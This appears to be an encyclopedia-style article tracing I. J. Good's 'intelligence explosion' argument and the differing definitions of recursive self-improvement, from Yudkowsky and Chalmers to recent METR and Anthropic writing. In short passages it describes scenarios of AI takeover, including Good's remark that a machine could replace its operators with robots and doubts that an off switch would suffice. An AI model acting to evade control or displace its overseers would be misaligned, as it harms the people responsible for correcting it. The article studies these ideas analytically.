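# Recursive self-improvement and the phrase "intelligence explosion" in expert and public discussion of AGI

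## Where the phrase "intelligence explosion" came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid increase in machine intelligence that would begin when machines can design better machines than people can. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in a 1965 paper. He argued that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than any engineer could design a better machine than any engineer could. That machine could then do the same, and people would soon be far behind. Researchers now usually call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), though they disagree about how much of the work machines must do alone for the term to apply.

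Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can do. Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best people at nearly all of those tasks. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set a very high bar for superintelligence, requiring it to be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. In most accounts, the self-improvement loop could start to run without people at about the level of AGI and would lead to superintelligence.

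*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes passages from Chalmers and 27 other publications, the oldest of which is Good's paper. Only a few of the terms in that collection, including "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement", caught on beyond the people who coined them.

### Good's three versions

Good (1916–2009) trained as a mathematician at Cambridge and spent the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, working partly as the main statistician in teams under Alan Turing and others. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, an interview with Banks (1996), he said that a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb about how brain cells work together had provoked the 1965 paper, as had the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network by Frank Rosenblatt that Good had evaluated at IBM's request.

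Good's visit to IBM also produced the first version of the argument. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the written version of a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. Nearly all of it concerns neurons and the Perceptron. Good was rather unenthusiastic about the Perceptron, and remarked that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. Near the end, he argued that once engineers have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one. An "explosion" will then "clearly occur", with machines taking over the problems of science and technology and nobody needing to work any more. He thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important task was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

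In the next paragraph, Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it came close to a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. He therefore considered it especially valuable to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

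Three years later, Good (1962) published a second version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of half-formed ideas that he edited. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and our ancestors were human for only the last million, so he reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine equivalent to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equivalent to the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would "unquestionably" follow, with major advances in medicine every month.

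In a note at the back of the essay, Good defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition is modest, since it concerns the rate of scientific progress and does not require that rate to be infinite or to keep rising.

The 1962 essay also contains doubts that are missing from the famous version. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", leaving people with machines that were excellent at looking things up but otherwise uninspired. In that case, he placed his hopes in specially bred human geniuses, though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. Another note suggests that a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, might have insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. One of his fellow editors added a paragraph in brackets, objecting that some scientific problems might be so intractable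 that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. This objection was published before the phrase "intelligence explosion", and similar objections are still central to the debate.

The widely quoted version came next, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could come up with improved ones. He wrote that the result would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

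Good's argument follows from his definition up to the point where the machine "could design even better machines." The explosion is a further claim, and Good gave no growth rate for it and no estimate of how much better each machine would be than the last. His proviso that the machine must tell people how to control it is also odd, because they would have to trust the machine before they knew how to control it.

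Bibliographies date *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* to either 1965 or 1966. Virginia Tech's catalogue gives 1965 as the copyright date of the volume it appeared in, the sixth of *Advances in Computers*. *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (Prasad, 2019) is among the sources that give 1966. The argument is older than either date. Good finished a first draft in April 1963, and in the sentence that contains "intelligence explosion" he cited his own texts from 1959 and 1962, along with a 1951 book review.

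### What the rest of the 1965 paper is about

The passage above is one paragraph in a paper of nearly sixty pages. Good opened with a sentence that few people quote: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." An economist had estimated the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", though he conceded that "the sign is uncertain". He also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

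Most of the rest is a theory of memory and meaning. Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to the activity of a large group of neurons called an assembly. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that keep reverberating after the assembly stops firing, and argued that what a sentence means to its hearer lies physically in the subassemblies it leaves active. On this account, storing meanings saves space. If people could word each idea in a hundred ways, a brain would need 10,000 links to connect two ideas by their wordings, but only one to connect them by their meanings.

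Good meant the theory to help engineers build the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that could use a conventional computer, and he expected people to teach it much as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. He thought the network's units might communicate through tiny radio transmitters. He was wrong about the radios, but his guess about neural networks has held up far better than any of his predictions about dates.

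### The dates, and a change of mind

Good made several forecasts about advanced machine intelligence. In 1959 he predicted a "really useful" artificial brain in 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found that by 1970 Good had moved to "c. 1994 ± 10".

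The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky also made predictions about machine intelligence. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and in 1967 he said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The forecasts that Muehlhauser quotes from those two years are about when the machines would come, and they don't mention machines building their successors. A 1970 magazine profile quoted Minsky as saying something much closer to Good's idea, but he denied having said it. Researchers were more divided than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

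Every one of Good's dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against him as a forecaster of engineering. The missed dates are no evidence either way about his main claim, which is that an explosion would follow if somebody built such a machine. In 1965 he wrote "more probable than not" of the date, which could be checked once it passed, but "unquestionably" of the explosion, which nobody could check until the machine existed.

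He grew more worried about the danger as he got older. By 1970 he was calling for an association to study the implications and explaining why an off switch might not be enough. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the forum Less Wrong, quotes him as saying that the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

The evidence that Good fully reversed his view comes from a single source, Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. It reproduces part of a biographical note that Good wrote in the third person in 1998, when he received a computing award. In the note, Good recalled the paper's first sentence, about the survival of man, and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to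 stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years. Barrat quotes the note at length and explains how he got it, and there is no obvious reason to doubt him. He calls Good's change of view a U-turn, but it looks more like a change in how likely Good thought extinction was, since Good had mentioned extermination alongside Utopia as early as 1959.

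### Turing, von Neumann and the claim for Condorcet

Turing, Good's old colleague, had anticipated at least part of the idea. He presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. But Turing had in mind a machine that learns, and the quoted lines don't mention one machine designing the next.

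The mathematician John von Neumann came nearer to Good's mechanism. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he discussed automata that build other automata. Below a "critical size", he argued, each automaton can make only simpler ones, and the line degenerates. Above it, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Von Neumann was using both of Good's key words from 1959 ten years earlier. Good's 1959 report cites a different work by von Neumann, not these lectures, so it is unclear whether he borrowed the image. Von Neumann was discussing complexity in general and did not compare the automata with people.

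Von Neumann's name is also attached to the word "singularity", which in mathematics means a point where a quantity goes to infinity or is otherwise not well-behaved. According to Prasad, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that von Neumann had spoken of accelerating technological progress as approaching such a point, beyond which human affairs would change radically. The remark was about technology as a whole and did not depend on thinking machines.

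Prasad would start the story much earlier, with the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. In 1785 Condorcet proved that a majority vote among independent judges becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided each is right more often than not. He expected better knowledge to improve education and health, which would supply more and better judges, who would in turn improve knowledge. The feedback is real, but to include it Prasad has to define the intelligence explosion hypothesis loosely enough that it doesn't require machines. The probability of a correct majority also levels off as it approaches 1, which is close to the opposite of exploding.

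### "Singularity", "seed AI" and "recursive self-improvement"

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used von Neumann's word "singularity" for what Good's machine would bring about. Prasad finds Vinge already writing in 1983 that rapidly self-improving AI would approach a technological singularity, but the version that spread is his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*. In it, Vinge quoted Good's definition, proviso and forecast, and added his own forecast that "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". Good's term refers to a process, whereas Vinge's refers to a limit on what anyone can foresee, so a person could accept either without the other. Growth might be very fast and still follow a predictable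 course, or a slow change might leave the world unrecognisable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, coined the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Some sources date it to 2001 and others to 2007. Cunningham takes the wording from "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a chapter in the 2007 volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, where Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The 2001 date matches *Creating Friendly AI*, which lukeprog lists among Yudkowsky's works from that year. The phrase therefore dates from 2007 at the latest.

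The new term changed the idea in two ways. First, Yudkowsky's seed AI understands and rewrites its own workings, whereas in Good's main argument a machine designs another machine. Good did consider self-improvement, in reply to a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design its own replacement, but he mostly had in mind a machine acquiring more equipment. Second, Good's loop begins with a machine that already outdoes everybody at everything, whereas a seed AI starts out far less capable and reaches "true" recursive self-improvement only after it has a significant level of general intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the two terms in *Superintelligence* (2014), where recursive self-improvement might result in an intelligence explosion if it continues long enough. In that usage, recursive self-improvement could also happen without an intelligence explosion.

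### What the word "explosion" adds

Good argued that a sufficiently clever machine could design a cleverer one. Calling the result an "explosion" also suggests a threshold, a chain reaction, great speed, and destruction at the end. Good's texts support some of these ideas much more strongly than others.

The threshold has the best support. Good described it as a "critical size" in 1959, a step past the lizard in 1962 and a doubled budget in 1965. But all three are guesses about cost that he made without measurements.

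Good's comparison with a chain reaction was weaker. He wrote in 1965 that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, which supplies the repetition a chain reaction needs. But a nuclear chain reaction dies out unless each splitting atom sets off, on average, at least one more. The equivalent for machines would be that each improvement makes the next one at least as large or as easy to get. If every new machine added only half as much as the one before, the improvements could continue forever and their total would never reach twice the first gain. Good's phrase "even better" is compatible with both outcomes, and he did not say which he meant.

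In 1959 Good predicted a very short transition, with more confidence than his reasons supported. In his 1965 argument he said that human intelligence would be left far behind but gave no timescale. The suggestion of destruction in "explosion" comes mostly from readers. When Good called a development explosive in 1962, he was looking forward to it. He did fear that the machines might wipe out the human race, but he attributed that danger to their goals and to whether people could control them, and it would exist even if the same machines were developed slowly.

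## What "recursive self-improvement" is used to mean

Yudkowsky's phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is now used for much more than a program that rewrites itself, and a single writer can use it in two senses within a month. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, applied the phrase to an AI "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The essay added, "We are not there yet". That same month, Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026), that he had spent months collecting evidence that a form of RSI had already started at the company.

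In his newsletter, Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version of RSI, in which an AI is smart enough to design its successor by itself, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity starts to speed up and the gains compound. He puts the chance of the maximalist version by the end of 2028 at 60%, but the evidence he gives is for the prosaic version, and he calls it suggestive but not conclusive.

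### Three thresholds

Cunningham, whose collection of definitions also appeared that June, returned to the problem later that year in a note written with Parker Whitfill for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. They found that everybody uses RSI to mean some kind of feedback in which the abilities of AI models help improve AI models, but that people disagree about how strong the feedback has to be. Some apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, which means that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Still others reserve it for growth that no longer needs people.

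The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses the term in the widest sense. "We've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time", he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. His examples included compilers (programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions), search engines and autocomplete, which all help engineers build the next round of technology. Whitfill and Cunningham put Elon Musk and Patel in the same group. The programmer Willison (2026) defines RSI almost as broadly on his blog, as "when AI systems help train their successors". The problem is that nearly everything meets so wide a definition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper that the METR note accompanied, that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement.

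Whitfill and Cunningham cite Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, as an example of someone who uses the super-exponential threshold. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert set three conditions for RSI. Models must be able to keep producing better models, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. He expects friction to prevent this, and he calls what he sees happening "lossy self-improvement" instead.

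Favaro and Clark's definition is the METR note's example of the third group, which requires AI to manage without people. "Without people" can mean several things. An AI that can design its successor alone might do so slowly and badly, or while people still work beside it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the writers in Cunningham's collection, names some of the stages. At "adequacy", AIs can only just keep a field going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", the field would go faster if the people left. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 definition of automated AI research requires far more than adequacy. The AI must be able to replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. A system at bare adequacy would seem to meet Anthropic's wording, but it might not speed anything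 up.

The two most demanding of the METR note's three thresholds therefore measure different things, autonomy and acceleration, and a laboratory could pass either one without the other. A laboratory that runs with no staff has passed the autonomy threshold, even if each new model is a smaller advance than the one before. Another laboratory might pass the super-exponential threshold because its growth rate rises every year, while still keeping a hundred people to choose its experiments.

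Some definitions fit none of the three groups neatly. Whitfill and Cunningham place the forum LessWrong among those who accept any feedback, but LessWrong's wiki entry, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, is stricter. It requires a system to improve its own ability to make improvements. The entry concludes that each step will then yield exponentially more than the last, which does not follow, because the ability to improve could grow by less each time. *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the policy organisation Institute for Security and Technology, gives a similar definition. It covers an AI that makes itself meaningfully more capable and then uses the improved version to make further improvements, so that the gains compound.

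Much of the apparent disagreement about whether RSI is happening comes from these differences. Karpathy holds that it has been going on for decades and Lambert holds that friction will prevent it, yet neither expects a sudden break. Karpathy thinks economic growth will stay in its old pattern, and Lambert thinks AI progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. According to the METR note, Patel uses the term loosely, as Karpathy does, but the two disagree about economic growth. Patel told Karpathy that he expects it to accelerate sharply once AI can truly replace a human worker.

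### Why the METR authors chose other words

Whitfill and Cunningham decided not to use RSI as a technical term. METR wants to forecast how capable AI will be, so they needed a term for accelerating progress. They use "self-sustaining acceleration", which Cunningham and colleagues define as a state in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training chips.

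In principle, one could test for this by freezing a company's headcount and its stock of chips. If the percentage rate of progress still rises as the company's AI gets better, the acceleration sustains itself rather than depending on more hiring and more chips. Companies are unlikely to agree to such a freeze, so the economists have to estimate the answer from a model and whatever data the companies release. Self-sustaining acceleration can also be temporary, because the loop may later run short of a necessary input.

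The new term doesn't specify who does the work. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, "R&D automatability", for the point at which AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers and at equal cost. People might still hold research jobs after that point, because of regulation or because companies are slow to change. The economists reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

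That last definition is clear, and useful in a model, but far from ordinary usage. An AI that became a thousand times more capable in a year and then levelled off would not meet it, though Good would surely have called that an explosion. An economist who denies that an intelligence explosion is coming could be using the term in either sense.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by contrast, uses RSI "very inclusively". His definition covers cases where people still do almost all of the work as well as those where AI does all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system. Its successors' intelligence may "explode", progress may only speed up by some multiple, or the gains may soon fizzle out. Someone who says that RSI is under way in this sense is therefore predicting very little about the future. The advantage of this definition is that people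 can name the process without first settling how it will end.

### What improves, and who checks

Technical papers describe models that "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve", and these similar terms obscure large differences. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and how much humans are still involved.

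They distinguish four things that a system can improve:

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | A model criticises its own draft and revises it, or an agent edits its own instructions and tools | 393 |
| Its training | A model generates data or rewards and trains on them | 340 |
| Its evaluator | A system builds a better judge of what counts as a good answer | 318 |
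| The research process | AI proposes ideas, runs the experiments and writes up the results | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The differences matter because some improvements last much longer than others. A revised draft helps with only one answer, a change to a model's training stays in that model, and a better research method can help every later model.

The classification also considers who checks the result. A person may review every change, or an automatic signal such as a software test may guide the changes while people audit the outcome and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall into the second of these three categories.

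This leads to the survey's main distinction, between "bounded self-refinement" and "open-ended" RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external measure of success. Open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or the process of improvement, and has no fixed external measure. The distinction concerns who decides what "better" means, which the METR thresholds do not cover. An AI that designed its successor entirely alone, but always to raise its score on a test written by people, would meet Anthropic's definition and still count as bounded.

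The closest published case they found to a closed loop is a system called A-Evolve-Training. Over several weeks, it ran all of a model's post-training, the stage that follows initial training on large amounts of text. It proposed changes, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no human in the loop. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was rising while its external results were not, and it adjusted its search to account for this. People still set the objective and the range of changes it could try.

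The paper counts are only a rough guide. One person classified the papers, partly by keyword rules, and about 54 of them are off topic. AI companies publish only some of their work, so the most advanced self-improvement loops may be missing.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI, to see whether they test for it. The paper distinguishes a better product from a better "improver", the procedure that proposes the changes. An unchanging procedure can keep producing better products, much as a good coach can improve a team every season without becoming a better coach. To show that the improver has got better, researchers need a swap test, in which they give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces. To show compounding, they would have to repeat the test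 and find that the advantage grows.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claim to have produced a better improver. Of these, 23 make some related comparison, but only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point and with the same budget. The other 22 claims may still be true, but those studies did not isolate the gain that would make the improvement recursive in the LessWrong wiki's sense.

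### Whose "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asked what the "self" in the phrase is. For Yudkowsky, it was a single program. That meaning fits an agent that edits its own instructions, but it fits less well when an AI company trains a new model, because the new model is a separate system and the old one may stay in use unchanged.

A looser answer is that the self is a family of models. Favaro and Clark imagine future versions of Claude that "could be continuously improved by Claude itself". Here "Claude" refers to a line of systems, each of which helps to build the next.

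In Clark's prosaic version, the "self" that speeds up is broader still and includes the whole company, with its engineers, chips and work habits. Karpathy's version has the broadest "self", since his examples go back to the Industrial Revolution and cover more or less the entire economy.

What counts as self-improvement depends on what a writer includes in the "self." An engineer who supplies better training data is outside help if the self is one model, but part of the self if it is the whole company. In their basic model, Cunningham and colleagues treat computing power as a fixed outside input, but they also describe a wider loop in which better AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips. A company could keep accelerating through this wider loop after its software had stopped getting better by itself, but that would be self-improvement only if the self included the company's customers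 and chip suppliers.

How people define the "self" also affects how they interpret experiments. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe studies in which success in discovering new algorithms depended heavily on the software around the model, such as how it divided a budget between many quick attempts and a few thorough ones. They warn against crediting such gains to the model's own abilities. But someone who defines the "self" as the model plus its surrounding software would credit all of the gains to it.

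Salvaggio uses the question to support a sceptical argument, comparing a fully enclosed system that feeds on its own output to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which produces noise. The comparison applies best to a sealed program and much less to a company, where people, customers and experiments constantly supply new information.

### One company, nine answers

At a hypothetical company, Oakmere, an AI writes most of the code, but people still choose the research. The yearly improvement in its models' capability, by some agreed measure, has doubled from 50% to 100%.

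| Definition | Is it RSI? | Is it an intelligence explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy: any feedback from technology to its own progress | Yes, and it was before the AI wrote any code | Yes, the same one that has been going on for decades |
| Ord: any share of the work, any size of gain | Yes | No, this is a rise in speed by some multiple |
| Clark, prosaic: a company's productivity gains compound | Yes, if the gains keep compounding | The definition leaves this open |
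| LessWrong wiki: AI gets better at improving itself | Perhaps; a swap test would help to show it | Not yet, though RSI could drive one |
| Lambert: a closed loop with growing gains and no friction | No, because people are still steering | No |
| Anthropic, and Clark's maximalist version: AI can build its successor alone | No, unless the AI could also choose the research | The definition leaves this open |
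| Chen and colleagues' survey, open-ended RSI: the system also changes its own criteria or methods of improvement | No, people still set the direction | The definition leaves this open |
| Cunningham and colleagues: self-sustaining acceleration | They avoid the term, and the facts do not show whether the acceleration sustains itself | No, capabilities are not heading for infinity |
| Good: machines that outdo everyone design better machines | The term came later | No, Oakmere has no such machine |

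The facts about Oakmere are the same in every row, yet one newspaper could report that RSI had arrived there, another could call the report false, and both could be right by their own definitions. Something similar has already happened with Anthropic. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), considered the claim that AI writes more than 80% of the company's code and judged that this was not yet genuine RSI, partly because people still decide what the AI should improve. Clark counted a rise in the company's code output as evidence for the prosaic kind of RSI.

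If Oakmere's growth stays at its doubled rate of 100% a year, it is still ordinary exponential growth. It becomes super-exponential only if the rate keeps rising, to 150% and beyond. Oakmere may also have doubled its speed by buying chips, in which case its AI contributed little to the increase. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that, in its model of AI research, progress can be rapid even if improvements do not amplify one another, and that they can begin to do so before anyone sees an acceleration.

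### A process and one possible result

In most of these uses, RSI refers to a process, and "intelligence explosion" refers to one possible result. Progress might instead settle at a faster but steady pace, or slow down as improvements become harder to find. Bostrom made the same distinction.

Lambert defines RSI as a loop that leads to an intelligence explosion. Under this definition, anybody who believes that AI is improving AI, but that the gains will shrink, has to deny that RSI is happening or find another name for what is happening, and Lambert did both. Ord would describe the same situation as RSI with gains that fizzle out.

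An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires something like recursive self-improvement, because it comes from machines designing better machines. Some people also use the term more loosely for any very fast rise in what AI can do. Humans could cause that kind of explosion by spending enough on chips, with little help from AI.

Theorists also give a formal reason to distinguish "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving." A survey by Chen and colleagues describes a proof that, under certain assumptions, a system that revises itself internally a finite number of times stays within the same class of computation. The system could still become vastly faster and more useful without leaving that class. By Ord's definition, a company could truthfully announce RSI even as its gains began to shrink.

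## The case for an explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion think Good was right about the main point but left too much out. Since 2010 several writers have tried to supply the missing steps, and the case is now much stronger than his one paragraph.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good's argument has roughly this form:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
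2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
5. That machine can design a still more intelligent one, and so on.
6. The result is an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the reason for the fourth step: if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people should manage something better than that machine. The trouble starts with "and so on", which depends on three premises that Good did not state:

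- Design ability rises with intelligence. Each machine has to be better than its maker at designing intelligent machines, and not just at chess or chemistry.
- Each step is large enough. Improvements that keep shrinking may add up to very little.
- Nothing outside the loop is scarce. If every new design needs rare chips or a year of experiments, a cleverer designer will spend most of its time waiting.

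Good assumed a more capable machine than his argument needed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers ultraintelligence sufficient to start the process but far more than is necessary. A machine that was very bad at poetry and law could still start it if it was good enough at AI research.

### Does design ability keep pace with intelligence?

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. All three claims hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest.

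To get from AI to AI+, he relies on an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, and this part of the argument has held up well. All the leading AI systems come from machine learning, and companies have been extending it for years.

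Chalmers argues for the step from AI+ to AI++ by restating Good's argument as a mathematical induction. He takes the first machine that is more intelligent than both its creator and any person, and calls the difference in intelligence between the machine and its creator δ. If every machine can build a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ, then enough generations will reach any level. He suggests treating δ as a ratio, so that the gains cannot become trivial. With a gain of 10% per generation, the machines would pass a hundred times their starting level in 49 generations.

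The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He says this is the most promising place to attack the argument. For example, a 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the machines' intelligence would end up only about 21% above its starting level.

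He replies that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in the things designed. He suggests, for example, that Turing designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example supports the thesis less than it seems to, because the thesis concerns how intelligent the product is, and Turing's computers were not intelligent. The example is evidence only that a gifted designer can make something that others can't. Also, plenty of people about as clever as Turing have designed nothing of importance.

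Chalmers offers a better defence by claiming less. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, over perhaps a hundred generations. The argument needs only some ability that makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability, and other abilities that rise along with it, so intelligence need not be a single thing. His example of such an ability is programming. If better programmers can build still better programmers, and scientific reasoning improves as programming does, then both will explode. Chalmers leaves open whether the abilities people care about do rise together.

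Two years later Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must beat its maker by at least δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether each machine can build such a successor, as Chalmers more or less concedes. He thought the prospects for a full explosion might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

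The same reply contains a parody that he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. It defines a "superteacher" as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. No such explosion has occurred, so an argument of this form proves nothing without evidence that the gains continue. A defender of I. J. Good can answer that a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, whereas a machine designer can replace the hardware and the algorithms, but Good's argument works only if that difference is large.

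If the thesis fails, Chalmers relies instead on speed and numbers. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years with hundreds of geniuses. Its individual thoughts might be no deeper than theirs, but it would still be far beyond us. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People may decide not to build such machines, or to prevent others from doing so, and the machines may not want successors.

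### How large is each step?

Yudkowsky treats the size of each step of self-improvement as a question about investment. An AI uses some of its mental work to get more computing power, run faster or improve its algorithms, which lets it do more mental work. He calls the gain the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in Fermi's pile led to an average of 1.0006 new neutrons, a number called k, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which appear at once, had reached a k of 1.0006 by themselves, the pile's output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same k can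 therefore produce slow or fast growth, depending on how long a generation takes. Yudkowsky adds that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent.

He describes three possible outcomes. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain of the same size requires exponentially more computing power and millions of copies of von Neumann accomplish only slightly more than one. If k is just above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI joins a world economy of billions of people and speeds it up gradually, a view he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. An intelligence explosion requires k well above 1 and a short generation time.

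Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, despite the large difference in ability.

Energy use supports the same conclusion. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When neurons evolved to do a job more efficiently, natural selection could have favored smaller brains that used less energy, and it would have done so if extra thinking had no longer been worth the energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lighting, for example, can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

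In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection applied roughly constant pressure and produced roughly steady gains in intelligence. He then "folds in" the curve by considering an AI whose own intelligence drives its improvement. The pressure grows as the AI improves, so the gains accelerate. He concludes that any AI improving itself without outside help will either get stuck or break through into an explosion, with little room for anything in between.

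One objection is that the largest human gains may have come from crossing one-time thresholds. People reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but much of the credit belongs to language, writing and large populations, which let knowledge accumulate. Greater intelligence would not bring the gains from inventing language a second time. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only 1% of the way past that threshold. AIs could make thousands of copies of themselves and transfer complete skills to one another, whereas people rely on talking. He also notes that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did, which would be surprising if the main threshold lay far in the past.

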